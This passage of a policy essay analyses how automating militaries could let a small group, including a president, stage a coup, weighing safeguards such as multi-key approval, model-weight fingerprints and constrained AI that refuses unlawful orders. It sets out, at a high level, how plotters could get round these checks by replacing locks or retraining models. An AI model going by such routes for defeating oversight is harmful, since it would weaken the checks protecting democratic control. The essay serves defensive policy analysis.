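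The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The 2023 version therefore presumably still applies, unless the department has changed it without saying so. Meanwhile, the department has continued with its plans for autonomous weapons. Vincent reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the proposed Autonomous Warfare Command.

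An update's definitions may matter more than its principles. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If the Pentagon decided that having an officer launch a weapon was enough human involvement, even if the weapon then chose its own targets for a week, the rule would look the same but many more weapons would satisfy it.

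NSPM-11 shows how easily a president can change such rules. It replaced President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, which had lasted less than two years.

### A president with fewer people to persuade

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that AI will increase the president's power over the rest of the executive branch as well as over the military. Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, where he learned how hard the federal bureaucracy is to govern. He says civil servants have a great deal of freedom, mainly because no president can supervise millions of employees. AI systems throughout the government could apply the president's preferences directly to each decision. To show the scale involved, he cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing video, where 20 people using AI now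 do work that used to need 2,000. A smaller staff includes fewer people who might object.

Rozenshtein describes four other ways in which AI could enlarge presidential power: more frequent emergencies, enforcement of every minor breach of the law, floods of government messages, and secret military systems that even their operators can't explain. Emergencies matter most to the question of who may change the constraints. More than 40 national emergencies are already in effect in the United States, and courts usually defer to presidents who declare them. If a president could waive a delay by declaring an emergency, the delay would restrain him very little. Rozenshtein adds that the president's own AI systems may soon assess the threats that justify an emergency. A waiver should therefore require a vote in the legislature rather than a declaration by the executive.

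Secrecy is a further obstacle, because legislators can't object to a changed constraint if they don't know it has changed. Rozenshtein borrows law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for an AI system that nobody fully understands and that the government also keeps classified.

Supporters of a strong presidency would answer that voters elect the president, not the civil servants who frustrate him. This objection applies only to lawful policies, but there it is serious, because an official who quietly stalls a lawful policy is also escaping democratic control. Rozenshtein thinks that today's tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for everything he describes. This seems too confident when it comes to AI systems standing in for the president across the whole government, since current models still make mistakes that agencies would have to catch.

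### Moving the rules into law

Forethought responded to these problems in 2026 with proposals for Congress, including one to put limits on autonomous weapons into a statute instead of a directive. At present a president can loosen the directive on his own. If Congress passed a law to restore the limits, he could veto it, and 34 senators would be enough to sustain his veto. If the limits were already in a statute, he would need majorities in both chambers to loosen them.

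Forethought's other suggestions are mostly about giving Congress the means to enforce such a rule:

- Whistleblowers in national security agencies should be able to take their concerns to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office should have more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI.
- Legislators and judges should use AI themselves, so that they can keep up with an executive that does.
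- Somebody should prepare a plan now for any future AI project run by the government, with a board that represents several interests, compulsory outside audits and powers that expire unless Congress renews them. A government that starts such a project in a crisis will probably use whatever plan already exists.

Forethought also wants the law to say how AI systems in government should behave. The more ambitious version would require them to follow the law. A more modest one would only forbid them to help undermine the constitutional order, though Forethought admits it would be hard to assess when a system was doing so. It also suggests that researchers at AI companies could jointly refuse to work on certain uses. The researchers have bargaining power because they are expensive to replace, but nobody elected them either, so the government's objection to Anthropic would apply to them too.

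Forethought thinks progress is realistic because Congress must pass a defence bill every year, and because a Congress controlled by the president's opponents would have reasons to want more oversight. It concedes that some rules would slow the military's adoption of AI and prefers those that would reduce capability only slightly.

Congress has so far focused more on organising automated forces than on constraining them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a section of the Senate committee's defence bill for 2027 that would authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget. The president can create such a command without Congress, as long as he notifies it within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm the four-star officer in charge. Confirmation would give senators a chance to ask who can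 alter the machines' constraints, but not a vote on later alterations. The Vanguard USA also mentions a Senate bill that would make the Pentagon's large AI suppliers report incidents.

Even a statute would protect the constraints only as long as Congress wanted it to. Congress can easily add a safeguard through the yearly defence bill, but it can remove one just as easily, in a text of more than a thousand pages that members can't realistically reject.

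## Whether safeguards and culture strengthen or weaken each other

Even a statute depends on people who want to keep it, so a country that automates its army can't do without loyalty altogether. How much loyalty it needs, and from whom, depends on how its safeguards combine with a loyal military culture. There are three possibilities:

- A substitute works when the other restraint is absent.
- A complement works only when the other is present.
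- A backstop works for a while after the other fails.

Suppose a safeguard and loyalty each fail in one coup attempt in ten, independently of each other. If they are substitutes, either can stop a plotter alone, so he succeeds in only one attempt in a hundred. He succeeds in 19 if they are complements, because stopping him then requires both to hold.

The table sorts the main safeguards by what would happen to them if the people around them stopped being loyal.

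| Safeguard | Relation to a loyal culture | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed orders | Substitute, but only against impostors | Even a selfish commander guards his own key |
| Approval by several key-holders | Complement | Enough key-holders have to be willing to refuse |
| Tamper-evident log | Complement | Someone has to read it and act |
| Several suppliers | Complement | Somebody has to order the uncorrupted machines to resist |
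| Fingerprint of model weights | Backstop, if machines won't start with altered weights | The check holds until someone alters it too |
| Constrained AI | Backstop | Machines keep refusing until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Compulsory delay | Backstop | The old rules hold until the wait ends or someone waives it |

None of the safeguards in the table can replace loyalty in a self-coup, where the president's signature is genuine. Constrained AI comes closest, and would replace loyalty if nobody could change the AI.

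A technical backstop is useful only if people act in the time it gives them. Suppose a court needs three days to have disloyal custodians arrested. The machines' refusals last long enough if retraining the fleet takes ten days, but not if an administrator can load an older, more obedient model in an hour. Loyalty can also be the backstop, as it was in August 1991, when coup plotters took the Soviet nuclear briefcases and commanders reportedly cut the plotters off from the nuclear command system.

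### Do controls wear away loyalty?

The British navy objected to nuclear codes on the grounds that they would insult its officers. This objection implies that people may behave worse when they feel distrusted. If so, adding safeguards could weaken the culture that most safeguards depend on.

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes the best-known test, a laboratory experiment with pairs of strangers. One member of each pair, the agent, was given 120 units of money and could hand over any amount to the other, the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave him free or require him to hand over at least 10 units. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

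In this version, the 72 agents gave an average of 23 units when free and 17.5 when controlled, so the principal's income fell from 46 units to 35. Most agents gave less under control, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. The principal's income did not consistently rise or fall as the minimum increased. A high minimum can make up for the resentment it causes by forcing selfish agents to give more.

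Later experiments suggest that how someone imposes control matters as much as the control itself. Kessler and Leider (2014), in *Procedural Fairness and the Cost of Control*, used a similar game with a minimum of only 4 units and varied who chose the minimum and when. In one treatment, the principal imposed it on the agent. In another, one player decided before either knew who would be the agent, so he might be restricting himself. In a third, both players had to agree to the minimum before they learned their roles. Agents held back effort only when the principal imposed the minimum on them alone. Control worked best when both players had agreed to it.

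Kessler and Leider also found that principals ended up worse off only if the minimum was weak and agents would have been generous without it. Several other laboratories had failed to reproduce the average loss, but they generally still found some agents who gave less under control.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for such harm. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, found some evidence of it. They paid online workers a dollar to extract information from 20 pictures of lacrosse matches, and let them skip any picture they called unreadable. For a second set of 20, they told some workers that they would not be paid if they skipped more than eight. Those workers got 5.5 per cent fewer pictures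 right than they otherwise would have. Among workers who had spent the most time on the first set, the fall was 8.7 per cent, and on the hardest third of the pictures it was 20.5 per cent. On the easiest third, control made no significant difference.

Herz and Zihlmann deliberately chose a control that did little to stop shirking, since a lazy worker could call a picture readable and type in nonsense. Their result therefore shows how much harm resentment can do, but not the benefit a well-designed control would bring. The pattern is still worrying for a force that relies on custodians. Spotting that an ordinary-looking software change is part of a coup would be one of the hardest parts of a custodian's job, and nobody could check whether they had really tried.

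These experiments provide only limited evidence about coups. The players were strangers with a little money at stake. Soldiers choose a profession full of rules, and may take a two-person check as a sign that the weapon is dangerous, especially if generals have to follow it too. The experiments also measured effort, and an officer who works less hard because a lock offends him may still be very unlikely to join a plot. Kessler and Leider's finding is the most useful for designing safeguards. A rule that binds the president and the generals as well as the technicians, and that everyone accepts before knowing who will hold office, should cause the least resentment. Such a rule could also restrain a self-coup.

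Armies provide better evidence that too many controls can teach people to lie. Wong and Gerras (2015) relied on discussion groups with officers from across the army, and report in *Lying to Ourselves* that untruthfulness is surprisingly common in the US military and that the institution encourages much of it. In the commentary *Army's paradox*, Allen, a retired colonel who taught at the same war college as Wong and Gerras, says soldiers report falsely because they face far more requirements than they can meet. Discussion groups can't show how often this happens, but Allen's explanation is plausible.

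The same thing could happen to key-holders. If one has to approve 60 orders a day and needs ten minutes to examine each, she has ten hours of work. She will soon start approving orders unread, and so will her colleagues. After a year, they will all know that a signature means nothing. That is much more dangerous than wounded pride, because it changes what they expect of one another. Wong and Gerras recommend cutting the number of requirements. According to CIMSEC's *Lying to Ourselves, Part One*, they also advise that leaders might have to accept a report of 85 per cent compliance in some areas. A four-of-seven rule should have no such tolerance, so it has to apply to few enough orders that key-holders can take every one seriously.

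Any loss of loyalty does most harm to safeguards that depend on it. In the earlier example, suppose a new control makes loyalty fail in two attempts out of ten instead of one. A substitute and loyalty would then fail together 2 per cent of the time, still far better than the original 10 per cent for loyalty alone. A complement would fail 28 per cent of the time instead of 19.

### A professional ethos for custodians

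If an automated force still needs loyalty, it needs it mainly from the custodians. Armies have given much thought to how they form officers. *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an Australian Army article, describes a bargain between soldiers and society. Soldiers accept "unlimited liability", meaning they may have to die or kill, and society gives them trust, esteem and considerable freedom to govern themselves. They earn this through long schooling, and they discipline colleagues who fall short.

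Custodians have only parts of this bargain:

- Key-holders would probably be officers, judges or legislators, who have already sworn an oath and have a public reputation to lose.
- Maintainers would be a mixture of soldiers, civil servants and contractors. American civil servants swear to support the Constitution, as officers do. Contractors generally don't, and military law covers them only in limited circumstances, such as accompanying troops in the field during a war.
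- Model trainers would mostly work for companies. They may know nothing about the history of coups, and may not know which of their models an army will use.
- Other company staff, including executives, answer to owners who want to keep a large customer happy.

The company's employees don't share the soldiers' danger. This could make them careless about what the machines do, but it also makes refusing less risky. An engineer can resign and have another job within weeks, whereas a captain who disobeys can go to prison. But if the engineer resigns without telling anyone why, the company will replace her with someone who objects less.

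The Australian article recommends that armies build AI expertise within the profession. It cites trials by Australia, Britain and the United States that introduced an "AI officer" to supervise algorithms during operations, and Finnish research that recommends having specialist officers and teaching every military leader the basics of AI. Having officers maintain the machines is the simplest way to put a loyal culture where it matters, because they bring their oath and schooling with them. But armies would be competing for a few thousand people whom companies pay extremely well. Officers who maintain the machines also stay in the president's chain of command, and he can transfer them.

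A country could instead extend professional duties to company staff. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers must take a leading part in research on arms control, partly because private companies are driving AI forward, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. The duties could resemble those of Canadian engineers, who must put public safety ahead of their employers' wishes. A provincial regulator can take away their licences if they don't. A law could require a licence for anyone who trains or maintains a military model. To get one, engineers would have to swear an oath, study some constitutional law and accept a duty to report secret attempts to loosen the model's constraints. If the schooling took six months and an engineer stayed for four years, the force would lose an eighth of her time. It would also lose some good engineers who refused to take part.

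A legislature should decide what this ethos requires by writing a short list of things custodians must refuse to do, and should leave the technical standards to the custodians. The Australian article says that the profession should lead in setting limits on AI rather than wait for policymakers. That is sensible for technical standards, but Finer warned that officers who see themselves as the state's true servants may overrule its government. Custodians who wrote their own code of conduct could do the same with far fewer people.

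Culture and good security also conflict. Security requires independent key-holders and teams that each see only part of the work, but officers learn to trust one another's loyalty by training and living together for years. Key-holders who have never met can hardly know whether the others would refuse an unlawful order. A public oath and joint exercises would help without requiring the same person to appoint them all. For example, all nine key-holders could practise refusing such an order in front of one another once a year.

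### Keeping human units and human posts

Another way to preserve loyalty is to keep some human soldiers in the army. The Forethought report proposed that only human soldiers should deal with an uprising at home. Human units can also stop a coup, as long as they don't depend on the drones' software.

A thousand soldiers might well lose a battle against a captured drone fleet, but they may be able to avoid one by arresting the few people who control it. Those people work in known buildings, so soldiers can arrest them if they arrive early enough. This is much easier than defeating a rebel army, which would mean disarming thousands of people. The need to arrive early is a reason to station the unit near the command centre, but from there it could just as easily seize the custodians for a plotter. Placing the unit under a different minister from the drones and requiring a court warrant for any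 arrest would reduce that danger but slow the unit down.

If each of the thousand soldiers cost 150,000 dollars a year, the unit would cost 150 million dollars a year, enough to buy 15,000 drones at 10,000 dollars each. A rich country at peace could easily afford the unit, but a country losing a war would be tempted to send the soldiers to the front or spend the money on drones. A leader planning a self-coup could then justify either choice as a military necessity.

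Keeping people in posts that machines could fill costs less money but can make a force slower. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, Australian gunners let a computer work out how to aim, but someone must check the result by hand against maps before they fire. In American trials, an AI targeting system has cut some targeting work from minutes to seconds. If a machine chose a target in ten seconds and a manual check took two minutes, the whole process would take 13 times as long, which could lose a battle against an enemy who doesn't check.

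People may also stay in a post after they have stopped doing the job. The article warns of "deskilling", in which officers who rely on AI lose the ability to judge a situation for themselves, and of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a decision he had no real control over. It proposes training officers with recommendations that look plausible but are wrong. An army could similarly slip a few unlawful orders into staff exercises to see who objects.

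Some human posts would hinder a plotter more than others. The most useful to keep are probably those of the legal advisers, the planners of domestic operations and the officers who release armed machines from their depots. Slower work in these posts would reduce fighting strength only slightly. Keeping a human driver in every supply truck would be expensive and would do little to stop a plotter if the drones in the capital were already charged.

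### Coercion outside the military

A loyal army and a drone fleet with strong safeguards could still leave a democracy exposed to coercion from outside the military. Brooks (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University who has worked at the Pentagon, argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that the military is no longer the only, or even the main, means of coercing a democracy. Brooks therefore thinks that the study of civil-military relations misses much of the danger.

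Brooks's most striking example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in January 2025 under Elon Musk. She describes how a tiny team of computer experts took control of the government's payroll, personnel and data systems. Within weeks it had put thousands of employees on leave and frozen or cancelled billions of dollars in spending. Many officials who had resisted Trump's plans in his first term now complied. She concludes that the administration had largely eliminated effective opposition inside the government "without a shot fired".

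Brooks's example shows that a few people with access to the right computers can now do what once took the cooperation of many officials. It is the best real evidence for the worry about automated forces, though it involves payrolls rather than weapons. This is true even if the team's actions were legal. Trump's supporters would say that an elected president was taking control of his own branch of government, and many lawsuits over the actions were still undecided when Brooks wrote.

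Brooks probably gives physical force too little weight. The team could lock officials out of their buildings because guards would have kept them out, and it had access to the computers because the president gave it authority. A legislature can keep meeting if someone stops its members' pay, but not if armed machines surround the chamber. Someone planning a self-coup could weaken his opponents by stopping their pay, but he would still need force against those who refused to give way.

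A president who controls payrolls and identity cards could also weaken the human units that are supposed to stop him. The legislature could put those units' pay and identity records outside his control, but this would require running a second set of both.

Brooks also points to private owners such as Musk, whose Starlink satellites the US military uses for army command and control, among other purposes. She says that he once prevented a planned Ukrainian attack by declining to provide the service in Crimea. If a drone fleet received its orders through such a network, the owner could stop a coup by switching the network off, so a plotter would need his cooperation, but he could also stop the country from defending itself. Brooks also observes that presidents have often used private contractors and CIA paramilitaries to escape the checks of Congress and the courts. A president who wanted few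 questions about an automated force might prefer to have contractors maintain it.

### An army of 100,000 and a force with 200 custodians

A hypothetical comparison shows how much these arrangements could change the smallest sufficient group. It assumes a human army of 100,000 soldiers and an automated force of equal strength with 200 custodians.

In the human army, the plotter sends 2,000 soldiers to the capital and can manage if a quarter of them refuse, so he needs 1,500 to obey. He also needs ten commanders elsewhere, who could defeat him, to stand aside. Including the plotter, the smallest sufficient group is therefore 1,511 people. He has to recruit 40 officers in secret beforehand, including the ten commanders, and the other soldiers get their orders on the night.

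In the automated force, the plotter always needs two operators to run the machines. If there are nine key-holders, five must approve an order. Two administrators can replace this lock unless the rules require five key-holders to approve the replacement too. If the AI refuses unlawful orders, he needs four trainers to remove that constraint. In the last arrangement, a human unit of 1,000 can stop him if 600 of its members turn out, so he needs 401 to stay in barracks. He recruits four of the unit's senior officers beforehand to keep them there.

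Each person he approaches in secret has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting him.

| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient group | People to recruit in secret | Chance that nobody reports him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human army | 1,511 | 40 | 1.5% |
| Machines that obey any valid command | 3 | 2 | 81% |
| Five of nine keys, with a lock that two administrators can replace | 5 | 4 | 66% |
| The same, but five key-holders must approve a new lock | 8 | 7 | 48% |
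| The same, with constrained AI | 12 | 11 | 31% |
| The same, with a human unit | 413 | 15 | 21% |

The safeguards raise the group from three people to 12, a real improvement but still far fewer than 1,511. Adding the human unit raises it to 413, but most of those soldiers need only obey an order to stay where they are, which they could easily do without knowing about the coup. If the drones could defeat the unit, the number would fall back to 12.

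The human army also has a protection that the last column leaves out. Even if none of the 40 officers talks, the plan still depends on 1,500 soldiers obeying on the night.

The fewer people a plot needs, therefore, the more loyal each must be for exposure to remain as likely. If 40 officers each have a 10 per cent chance of reporting the plot, 11 custodians would each need about a 32 per cent chance to be as likely to expose it. If the plotters had to recruit only four people, each would need about a 65 per cent chance.

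A country could afford to try. If it now spends 1,000 dollars per soldier teaching 100,000 soldiers about the constitution, the same money would provide 500,000 dollars for each of the 200 custodians. But nobody knows whether any amount of schooling can make a person three times as willing to report a president.
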